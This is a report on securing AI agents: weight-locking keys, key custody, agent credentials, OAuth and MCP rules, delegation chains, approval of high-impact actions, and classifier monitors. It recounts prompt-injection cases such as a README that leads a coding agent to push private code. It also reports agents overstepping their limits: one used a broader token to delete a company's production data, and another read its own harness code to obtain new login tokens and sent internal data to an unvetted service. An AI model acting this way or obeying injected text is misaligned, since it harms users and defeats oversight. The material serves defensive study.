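Commercial chips do not yet meet these requirements, and Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable ones will arrive in time as an open question. Laboratories have to persuade chip makers to meet them early in a chip's design. Better chips would also concentrate trust in their manufacturers, because someone who altered a chip in the factory could install a hidden way around all of its protections.

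### Weights that work only with a key

Another line of research changes the weights themselves so that a stolen copy is useless without a key. The key in this case is not an ordinary encryption key. In ADALOC, the method of Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, it consists of the positions and values of a small set of especially influential weights. If S is that set of positions and θᵢ is the weight at position i, the key is

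κ = {(i, θᵢ) : i ∈ S}.

To lock the model, the owner sets those weights to zero. To unlock it, an authorized user writes the original values back.

Earlier locks often failed when an owner updated the model, because further training changed the weights and undid the lock. ADALOC updates only the weights that make up the key. On CIFAR-100, an image classification test with 100 categories, the updated model scored 1.02 percent without the key, about the same as guessing. Models protected by earlier schemes scored up to 87.01 percent without their keys. With the key, the ADALOC model was about as accurate as one whose owner had retrained all the weights.

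Wang and colleagues tested image classifiers and BERT-type language models, which are much smaller than frontier models and perform different tasks. They assumed an attacker who could retrain the stolen model with only limited relevant data. A state that had stolen most of a frontier model might have much more data. They also excluded attacks that break the protected hardware. An attacker who reads the running model from memory also gets the key values, so the lock does not protect weights in use.

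El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, have a different aim. They want a developer to publish a model's weights while reserving some of its abilities for people with a key. The key rearranges about 5 percent of the weights without changing their values. A calculation with two weights shows why the order matters. With inputs 3 and 1 and weights 2 and 5, the result is

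2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11.

Swapping the weights gives

5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 17.

The same published weights can produce two different models, one from their public arrangement and one from an arrangement that requires a key. The developer trains both arrangements together from the start, then teaches the restricted ability to the keyed one while training the public one to keep its earlier behaviour.

In one experiment, the keyed model learned 400 invented biographies perfectly, while the public model recalled none. In another, the keyed model learned Spanish and the public model did not improve. El Feghali and colleagues report that the lock resisted attempts to recover the restricted abilities through further training. Passwords in a prompt are weaker. Earlier research showed that training on a few examples could recover the abilities they hid.

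The models had only 180 million and 650 million parameters, too small to have dangerous knowledge, so Spanish and biographies stood in for it. Developers also cannot add the lock to a finished model. If the method works at a larger scale, the key will need exceptional protection, because a leak would unlock every downloaded copy at once and the developer could not change the lock.

### Who should hold the key

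The developer has the strongest claim to the key for a private frontier model. It knows which software it has reviewed, it loses the most if someone steals the weights, and it can refuse to release the key again when it discovers an attack. Corvex makes this case for model owners who rent other companies' machines. However, customers can lose a service they depend on if the developer withdraws permission or its key broker breaks down. Giving the developer the key also does not protect the weights from the developer's own leadership.

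A cloud provider can offer guarded buildings and round-the-clock staff, and customers already rely on it to prevent physical tampering. Letting it manage the keys as well requires more trust, because a provider that holds both the keys and the machines can decrypt the weights without attacking anything. A thief who compromises the provider may be able to do the same.

The argument for giving customers the keys is independence. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) praises models that people can run on their own infrastructure and says Americans should have more control over the technology they rely on. The letter is about open-weight models, which need no key, but a hospital using a private model has the same interest in keeping its service running. The argument is strongest when a customer has trained a model on its own confidential records, because the weights may reveal them.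 But giving a customer an unrestricted key to a developer's private model amounts to giving away the weights.

A government could contribute protections that companies cannot buy. Thiergart and colleagues note that some encryption devices certified by the US National Security Agency are available only to the government and its contractors, and they question whether private vetting of staff is good enough against the most capable states. A government with a veto over key release could also stop a company from secretly moving a dangerous model. But a government that held the whole key could use the model without the developer's safeguards, and foreign customers who want AI under their own country's laws would have reason to object. The government's key store would also be an obvious target for other states.

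The Weight Custody Manifest divides some of this power by requiring both the builder and the custodian to sign the release policy. But a dishonest custodian who can use the model key alone could still run altered broker software that ignores the policy. Splitting the key between them would prevent this. For a private frontier model, the developer could hold one share and an independent custodian the other, with the machines in a guarded building. For the most dangerous models, a government could hold a share, which would let it block a release but not run the model alone.

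## Separate credentials for agents

A model running as an agent sends requests to other systems, which need to identify whose authority it is using. The user can lend the agent her own credentials, or her organisation can give the agent separate credentials that also record whom it is acting for.

### What borrowing loses

An agent that logs in as its user can immediately do everything the user can, and nobody has to write new access rules. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that agents should have their own identities instead of impersonating users. But they still want an employee's assistant to be able to inherit her access to documents without the company rewriting its policy.

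One reason is that a borrowed login has no limits narrower than the user's. An engineer may be able to delete databases and read payroll records, and an agent that logs in as her to fix a failing test can do both. If the agent has its own identity, the system can require each action to pass several tests together. Let U be what the user may do, A what the organisation lets this agent do for anyone, and D what the user has delegated for this task. Then

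permitted actions = U ∩ A ∩ D.

With a borrowed login, the permitted actions are simply U.

When an agent borrows an engineer's credentials, the log also becomes unreliable, because it records her name whether she or the agent deleted a file. A shared administrator account is worse. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, points out in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* that the log then shows a service account but not who wanted or approved the change.

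Sharing a password also makes an agent's access harder to withdraw. To stop an agent that has her password, the engineer has to change it, which also cuts off her other devices and programs until she updates them. An administrator can revoke a separate credential without affecting her.

Some systems combine the two approaches. Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that diagnoses and repairs cloud systems, normally uses its own identity. According to Microsoft's *security overview*, if that identity lacks a permission, the agent asks the user to approve the operation. It then uses the user's credentials for that operation only, and the system does not keep them afterwards.

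An agent's identity may reveal little about the agent itself. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs in the cloud, shows which machine or container is running but not which model weights. Someone could swap the model inside the container and keep using the old identity.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone steers into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to the directory that held the system's billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file told the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

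Agents are easy to confuse because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who asks an agent to summarise a customer's message for her team. The message contains a line telling the agent to ignore its instructions and delete all her email. If the agent follows that line, the mail service receives a valid request made with Alice's authority. This attack is called prompt injection, and here the attacker only needs to send a message that the agent will read. Web pages and files in code repositories can carry similar instructions. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent with a GitHub token that follows instructions hidden in a README file and pushes private code to a public repository.

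A separate credential limits the damage but doesn't prevent the confusion. If Alice's agent can read and send mail but not delete it, it can't erase her mailbox, but it could still send the contents to the attacker.

In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal also warn that someone with few permissions could teach a shared agent a habit, which the agent's memory then carries into an administrator's session. They propose letting each caller's role determine which tools, memory and credentials are present before the agent starts reasoning, so that the environment can restrict the caller's authority but the agent can never expand it.

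Common software for building agents does not enforce such limits by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that all three let a developer choose which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorized with its actual arguments. With default settings, an agent given a payment tool can therefore use it without any check that the recipient and amount are authorized.

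*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore applies least privilege at five levels. The examples here are for an assistant that pays approved invoices.

| Level | What the system decides | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent can see | Invoice search and payments, but not payroll |
| Calls | Whether the current step needs the tool | No payments while the agent is still searching |
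| Arguments | Which object, recipient or amount is allowed | Only the supplier and sum on the approved invoice |
| Data | How much the tool returns to the model | Only the last four digits of an account number |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent may receive | Invoice search only |

### One request from sign-in to expiry

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to her account at a service without revealing her password. She signs in and consents, and an authorization server gives the program an access token, which the service accepts in place of her login. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail".

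Two extensions make OAuth more useful for agents. Token Exchange lets a program trade one token for another, and the new token can identify both the user and the agent. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permission for one action on one resource, whereas an ordinary scope might cover every dashboard in a company.

Vuppala follows a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for permission to view a customer's dashboard. With the two extensions, her request could go as follows:

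1. Emily signs in. This establishes who she is, but not what the assistant may do for her.
2. The assistant finds the dashboard in a catalogue that shows only what Emily may discover. A policy check confirms that she may ask for access.
3. Emily confirms the exact request.
4. The assistant exchanges her token for one that names them both.
5. The new token covers a single action, submitting one request for viewing access to that dashboard.
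6. The request system verifies the caller, compares the submission with the token and accepts it once.
7. The token expires, even if the assistant has not used it.

The new token amounts to a short statement, here with an invented lifetime:

(Emily, assistant, submit a request for viewing access, customer dashboard, 10 minutes).

Networks sometimes lose replies, so the system also has to handle repeated requests. If the assistant resends an identical request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A request for a different dashboard needs a new confirmation.

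Giving an agent its own identity matters most when it attempts something it isn't supposed to do. In one of Vuppala's tests, a tester told an agent that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request it was supposed to file and tried to change the permissions itself. In Vuppala's design, the application can identify the caller as the agent and reject the change. A separate service holds the credential that changes permissions, and it acts only on an approval recorded in the workflow. If the agent had used an administrator's login, the application could not have distinguished it from the administrator.

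With either extension, Emily's organisation still has to decide what she may delegate, and the service that receives the token has to enforce that decision. Ibrahim and Li add that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, while agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. An agent can request a new token for each unexpected action, but the organisation then needs a fast way to judge those requests.

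### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to outside systems. The protocol's latest version is dated 28 July 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An MCP server offers tools or data, and an MCP client is the agent or the application that runs the agent. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, explains that in OAuth's terms the MCP server is the service being accessed, the MCP client is the program seeking access, and a separate authorization server issues the tokens.

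The current authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) require a client to name the intended server when it requests a token. The server must check that the token was issued for its use. If an assistant is connected to a company's mail server and to a calendar server run by a thief, the thief could take the token that the assistant presents to the calendar server and try it on the mail server. Under these rules, the mail server rejects the token because it was issued for the calendar server.

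The July version also clarifies how clients handle the credentials they use with authorization servers. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, a client must store these credentials under the server that issued them, must not use them with another server, and must register again if the authorization server changes.

These rules have two weaknesses in practice. WorkOS says that many implementations still leave out the target's name and the server's check, although neither requirement is new. The more fundamental weakness is that authorization in MCP is optional, although Ibrahim and Li write that MCP requires OAuth 2.1. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) says that implementations supporting authorization over HTTP "should" follow the specification. It tells programs that connect locally, through standard input and output, to take credentials from their environment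 settings instead, which other code in the same process may be able to read. Microsoft mentions a coding agent that someone steered into reading such settings, where it found a working key.

MCP also recommends that clients start with minimal scopes and ask for more when they need them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds that in real tables of scopes, two different permissions can both be minimal for the same task, so this advice does not always identify a single scope. For example, an agent that has to rename one file might choose between permission to rename any file in a folder and permission to do anything to that one file. Each allows something the other does not, so someone has to decide which extra access is less dangerous. The study generated its tasks from the scope tables, so it does not show how often working agents face this choice.

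### Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach

Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. Yu and colleagues object that agents still end up holding OAuth and MCP tokens, so a single successful prompt injection can expose an account for as long as the token works. They cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills (reusable packages of instructions and code), which found that 520, about 3 percent, leaked credentials in ways an attacker could exploit.

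An intermediary can hold the credential instead. The agent asks for an operation, and the intermediary checks the request, adds the credential and returns the result.

In MiniScope, the agent first submits a plan. The system groups tool calls by the OAuth scopes that permit them and treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. It then looks for the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the plan. In simplified form, let cₛ be the sensitivity of scope s, and let xₛ be 1 if the system selects that scope and 0 if not. The system minimises

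Σ cₛxₛ,

provided that every planned call is covered by at least one selected scope. Suppose a task involves reading and sending mail, and that the reading scope has a sensitivity of 8, the sending scope 1 and full access 30. The system selects reading and sending, for a total of 9. It asks the user to grant any permission that she has not already granted, and it blocks calls outside the granted scopes.

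Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests based on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It added between 1 and 7 percent to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set in 70 to 83 percent of cases and open-source models in 20 to 34 percent. They also found that six real connectors had more permissions than necessary. MiniScope can't distinguish between two uses of the same scope, so an agent with permission to send mail can still send the wrong message. The design also covers only single agents.

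SUDP ties approval to one exact operation. Suppose an agent wants to push a change to a branch of a code repository. It makes the request in the usual way, but with a reference in place of the token. A custodian, the program that guards the token, turns the request into a standard description o and supplies a random number r that works only once. The user reviews o on her own device, which calculates

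β = H(r, H(o))

and signs it. H is a function that turns data into a short fingerprint. If the agent changes the branch after she approves, the fingerprint of o changes and the signature no longer matches. If the agent submits the same approval twice, the custodian sees that r has already been used. The device also releases a key that unlocks the stored token, so someone who copies the custodian's disk gets only encrypted data. The custodian then carries out the operation and gives the agent the result.

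In tests by Yu and colleagues, a direct call took 0.45 milliseconds and a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds. They ran the tests on one machine with a simulated signing device and left out the time a user needs to read the request. A five-second review would take about 4,000 times as long as the call. Users can avoid this delay by signing a standing approval for many operations, which keeps the token hidden but means they no longer review each use. SUDP cannot protect a token from someone who takes over the custodian while it is handling a request, and it carries out a harmful operation if the user approves one.

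Microsoft adopted an intermediary after an agent got around its controls. During an early test of Azure SRE Agent, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of the software that ran it, worked out the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to disk. A separate, short-lived credential was not enough because the agent could obtain another.

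In the redesigned system that Mehta and Agarwal describe, tools receive a reference to a credential, and a proxy outside the agent's virtual machine replaces it with the real credential as the request leaves. Each reference can be used once, for a single tool call, destination and operation. Microsoft reports no measurements of how well this works. Its documentation is also unclear about whether credentials enter the virtual machine. Mehta and Agarwal write that they never do, but the security overview says that a separate service gives a short-lived token to the tool's process, which runs inside the virtual machine. The overview later says that tool code never handles tokens. If the token does reach that process, hostile code there might be able to copy it.

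Agents can also encounter secrets in the data they read. In another incident, the agent found a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. An intermediary that handles logins does not prevent this. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tools' output before the model reads it.

### The database deletion of April 2026

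Better credentials could have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's production data. According to Crane, the agent's own credential failed, so it searched for another and used his token for managing web domains. That token could also delete the production data.

A token limited to domain records would have made the hosting company's system refuse the deletion, whoever sent it. If an intermediary had held the token, the agent's search would have found only a reference to it, and the intermediary could have rejected the deletion because the grant covered only domain changes. A sender-constrained token would also have been harder to misuse, because it works only with a secret key belonging to the program it was issued to. But an agent that can search the disk might find that key too.

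Giving the agent a separate identity would have changed little if the old token had stayed in place. The agent would have switched from its own credential to Crane's. A company that introduces agent credentials therefore also needs to find and remove any broader credentials its agents can read.

### Passing authority down a chain

Agents also hand work to other agents. Ibrahim and Li describe a coding agent that passes part of a developer's task to an agent that handles tickets. Each agent should pass on no more authority than it received. If Gₖ is the authority at link k, then

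G₀ ⊇ G₁ ⊇ G₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Gₙ.

Ordinary OAuth was not designed for such chains, and the developer's request would need several tokens nested inside one another. Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, make the narrowing part of the token itself. The service starts with a secret key K and calculates a signature s₀ for a new token. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction and calculate a new signature from the old one:

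s₁ = F(s₀, "this repository only")
s₂ = F(s₁, "read only").

F is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The coding agent can pass on s₂ with the list of restrictions. The next agent can add more restrictions but cannot recover s₁, so it cannot remove "read only". The service has K, so it can recalculate every signature and check that the last one matches.

The mathematics ensures that authority does not grow, but someone still has to choose how much to pass on. Zhou and Zhang note that some systems let a model select the permissions that best match a task's wording. Hostile text might then influence the choice. The system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output. When the agent later delegates, it proposes what authority a sub-agent should receive, but that authority has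 to come from within the ceiling. A hidden instruction in a README could still lead to misuse of permissions within the ceiling.

Narrow permissions also do not guarantee that the last agent in a chain does what the user meant. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that small misunderstandings can spread along the chain if each agent complies with any request that breaks no firm rule. The paper proposes that agents question ambiguous requests or ask a person, although this would slow the work.

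When a user withdraws permission, every agent in the chain has to lose access, and expiry times alone may not achieve this quickly. Suppose each agent can issue the next one a token that lasts an hour, and the user withdraws her permission just after the first agent receives its token. If each agent issues the next token just before its own expires, the third agent's token can remain valid for almost three hours after the withdrawal. The system can prevent this by requiring that no token outlast the one it came from, so that all the tokens expire within an hour of the withdrawal. To stop the agents sooner, the services have to check whether the original permission still stands.

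Shared agents complicate this. Suppose two analysts each have an agent that uses the same translation agent. If one analyst withdraws her permission, the translation agent should stop working for her but not for her colleague. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records delegations as a graph, with agents as points and grants as the lines between them. Withdrawing a grant removes a line, and a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent route to it remains valid. The translation agent must still keep the analysts' permissions separate. Otherwise, it could keep opening the first analyst's documents using the second analyst's permission.

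Some effects of a permission also last after it is withdrawn. A message may already be waiting to be sent, or a sub-agent may have stored a copy of a document that the user can no longer open. Withdrawing permission therefore has to cancel pending operations and apply to stored copies as well as tokens.

### When every permission is proper

Suppose one agent prepares payroll reports, and its own credential lets it read salaries and write to a folder shared with the finance team. A second agent prepares updates for outside consultants, and a separate credential lets it read that folder and send email. Each permission makes sense for the agent's job. But if the first agent saves a salary table in the folder and the second attaches it to an update, the salaries leave the company even though neither agent exceeded its permissions.

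This example is invented, and publicly reported incidents have mostly involved credentials that were too broad or badly protected. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines at the design stage how permissions spread across several agents could combine, so that an organisation can redesign risky arrangements or add approvals.

A smaller version of this happened within a single agent at Microsoft. Azure SRE Agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free online text-recognition service, uploaded the screenshot and read the result. The agent was allowed to view the screenshot and its network permitted the connection, but the combination let it send internal data to a company that nobody had vetted. The screenshot was only a test image. Microsoft now blocks outgoing connections by default.

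A monitor can also check requests against a session's history. Bounded Agents, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, tracks what agents have already done and rejects prohibited combinations, such as an external message after a salary lookup. Its guarantee depends on the monitor processing one request at a time. If the monitor checked two simultaneous requests against the same history, it could allow both and miss the prohibited combination.

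Someone also has to list the combinations of permissions, and fifty permissions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, most of them harmless. Labelling the data can be simpler. A single rule that data labelled "salary" must not leave the company covers every route through every agent. However, the label has to stay attached to the data at every step, even when a model summarizes the figures in its own words.

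## Approving a high-impact action

A credential can permit an action that its owner would still want to review first. An agent that pays a company's suppliers needs permission to make payments, but the company may want a person to check a $48,000 transfer to an account it has never used. If the agent asks for approval of every action, people stop reading the requests. The company therefore has to decide in advance which actions require approval.

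### Four tests of impact

An action is high-impact if it is hard to reverse, affects many people or systems, binds a third party, or widens the agent's own permissions. Wider permissions count because the agent can then do things that nobody has assessed.

Two actions that look alike can differ in whether they can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues count drafting an email as reversible and sending an external email as irreversible. They make the same distinction between flagging a database entry and deleting a database.

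Developers of coding agents apply similar tests when deciding what to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more than twenty default rules, which cover irreversible loss, weakened security, dealings with untrusted code or services, and changes to shared systems. One rule stops the agent from changing its own permission settings. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, lists much the same actions, including searching for credentials and sending private data to untrusted destinations.

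Some actions are harder to classify because their impact adds up. A single $2 payment is trivial, but an agent that makes 10,000 of them has spent $20,000. The system therefore has to apply the tests to the running total as well as to each payment, and the total has to include payments by all agents that act for the same principal.

When an agent changes a shared code library, the high-impact step is publishing the new version. Other programs may download it automatically, and withdrawing it does not remove it from machines that already have it. A change that is still on a private branch is easy to undo. Anthropic's rules similarly let an agent push code to its own working branch but not directly to the main one. If the library checks logins, the change might also widen the agent's permissions.

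An email can commit a company to a contract. The agent uses the same tool and permission to accept a supplier's price as to arrange a lunch, so the system has to check the email's content. If the wording might amount to an offer or an acceptance, the cautious approach is to treat the email as binding and ask for approval before sending it.

Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist, proposes sorting whole systems instead. In FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, he describes three levels: advisers that only propose, agents that take reversible actions within tight limits, and agents whose actions have legal, financial or security consequences. The levels help an agency decide what to buy and how thoroughly to evaluate it. They don't determine which actions need a person's approval, because a third-level agent still spends most of its time reading files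 and drafting text.

### What a sound approval contains

A lecture on authorization at UT Austin divides an action that affects an outside system into four steps. The agent states what it wants to do (intent), and someone approves it (approval). The program checks again just before acting (recheck), then verifies the result against the outside system instead of relying on the agent's report (receipt). According to the lecture, approval exists only where somebody builds it. For example, the coding tool's permission prompts never appear if a grading program posts marks directly to a university's course system.

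The approver has to see the exact action and what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents harming files, found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to the harm in 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

As with requests for weights, the approval should apply only to that content, work once and expire soon. Many tools also offer broader approvals. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Approval for the whole session is a standing permission, since nobody reviews the later actions.

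The agent must also be unable to produce the confirmation itself. An agent that controls a user's browser might be able to click "approve". Requiring a touch on a hardware key prevents this because software cannot press the button. But a key without a screen signs whatever the computer sends it, so the touch proves that a person was present but not what she read. For large sums, the transaction details should appear on a separate device that the agent does not control.

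### A bank transfer, step by step

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a payment protocol that, like SUDP, ties an approval to a fingerprint of one exact operation. They work for ChainIT, the company behind it, so their paper is more useful as an account of the mechanism than as evidence that it works. Suppose an agent wants to pay a supplier's invoice for $48,000. A simplified version, with a hardware key in place of their biometric check, goes as follows:

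1. The agent writes the transfer in a fixed format, T, which includes the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency, a one-time number and an expiry time.
2. The payment system checks that the agent may propose this transfer and calculates a fingerprint, d = H(T).
3. The company's treasurer reads the payee, account and amount on her own phone. She touches her key, which signs d.
4. The system sets aside $48,000 of the budget and issues a credential that works once, for this transfer, within ten minutes.
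5. Immediately before sending the money, the program connected to the bank calculates the fingerprint of the instruction it is about to send, T′. It continues only if H(T′) = d.
6. The system records the bank's reply.

Suppose a thief changes the supplier's account number in the company's records two minutes after the treasurer approves the payment. If her approval referred only to the invoice number, the payment program would look up the supplier, find the new account and send the thief $48,000. The amount and the supplier's name would still be correct. If her approval contains the fingerprint, the program blocks the payment, because the new account in T′ means the two values don't match.

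The fingerprint does not help if the thief changes the account before the treasurer sees the request. She then approves the wrong account, and every later check succeeds. She needs an independent way to verify the account, such as calling the supplier on a number she already has. The number must not come from the agent or the invoice. At a conference covered by MeriTalk (2026), Dan Carroll of Dell Federal recommended such calls for sensitive requests because convincing AI impersonations have made voices and faces unreliable.

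Most payments need no such ceremony. In ChainIT's design, the agent acts alone within the limits that its principal has set, and a person has to approve a new payee, a changed destination, a higher value or a payment method that nobody can reverse. (The largest transfers could require two approvers.)

### Limits that do not ask anyone

A spending cap limits the damage even when nobody is paying attention. If an agent may spend C a day and the company takes T days to notice a problem, the loss is at most

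C × T.

If a problem goes unnoticed for 30 days, a cap of $500 a day limits the loss to $15,000. Like a session monitor, a cap can fail if the system checks two requests at once. With $500 left, two payments of $400 could both pass. Blackburn and colleagues therefore reserve the money before issuing the credential, so only $100 is available for the second request. Caps suit money and messages, which are easy to count, but are little help against a single catastrophic act, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

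A delay is better for deletions. After an agent deleted PocketOS's data, Railway announced a 48-hour window for undoing such requests. A delay works only if the person who can cancel gets a notice that the agent cannot suppress, and if the window is longer than she usually takes to read it. A 48-hour window does not help someone who is away for a long weekend. Delays also do not suit urgent actions, such as a payment due today or a repair to a failing server.

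Reversible staging lets the agent act on a copy or in a workspace that the system can restore. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval methods for coding agents in a harness that rolls back a blocked command and tells the agent why. It also includes YoloFS, a system that has no approver and instead summarizes the changes after every command. With staging, a reviewer can judge what a command did to the files, which is much easier than predicting it from the command. But the harness can restore only what it controls. It can't undo a sent email or payment, so the system has to hold outside effects until someone or something approves them.

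Permissions can also change with the evidence about the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that has passed tests in calm markets. If markets become turbulent, those tests no longer justify the same freedom. The system might lower the agent's trading limit, require a person's approval, or restrict it to making recommendations. When new evidence supports more freedom, the limit can rise again, up to a ceiling set by the agent's principal.

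This creates a problem for actions that are already waiting. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and puts it in a queue. The limit then falls, which creates version 42. A program that treats the queued order as approved would send it anyway. Shajari's design compares the versions just before sending, rejects the old order and requires a new authorization. The same check would work for a person's approval. Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading, and it requires somebody to have recorded which evidence justifies which permission. A change in a condition that nobody listed would not change the agent's authority.

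### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's first post on auto mode reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Most requests are harmless and a careful user would accept them too, so the high rate alone does not show carelessness. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others. But a user may reject a plan because it is poor engineering, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

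Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode, which uses a language model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

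| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows what a person adds to the classifier. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5 percent. In this experiment, adding human review would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, although people who reach 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product that performed better. Even with these caveats, the gap is too large to consider routine prompts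 a serious safeguard.

Outside the laboratory, many users avoid permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reported cases of harm in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Because the study collected only harmful cases, it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

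Developers who carefully review an agent's code are not much less likely than others to approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code does not show everything the agent's commands did, such as copying a password.

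Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. The association remained. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed, were less likely to approve without close review four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The survey data are self-reported, and the sample is not representative.

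*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether rules written in advance help people stop an agent from overreaching. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group decided on every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. The third group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

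| Group | Prompts per person | Time spent | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model passed on doubtful actions | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules first | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The rules did badly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. A "never" rule stopped an action even if nobody was paying attention, but participants wrote only 16 of these. The difference between the second and third groups was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, and some participants may simply have wanted the lounge pass. The study measures whether people keep an agent to its task, which is a stricter standard than preventing harm.

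### What developers put in place of prompts

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model call that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input because they could sway it towards approval, and removes tool results because they may contain hidden hostile instructions. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first flags. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user to decide.

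OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user under the old system. The reviewer approved 713 of those and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals, so it stopped to ask a person only 3 times.

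The developers' own tests and those they commissioned measured these errors:

| System | What the test used | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first version | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Auto mode, first version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |
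| Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond the user's intent | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% |

The rows come from different tests, so they do not show which product is better. The 17 percent figure, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is the only one based on real mistakes. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The last figure is the miss rate for running hostile code and sending out secrets or files. It rises to 9.8 percent when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the additional misses were mostly less serious.

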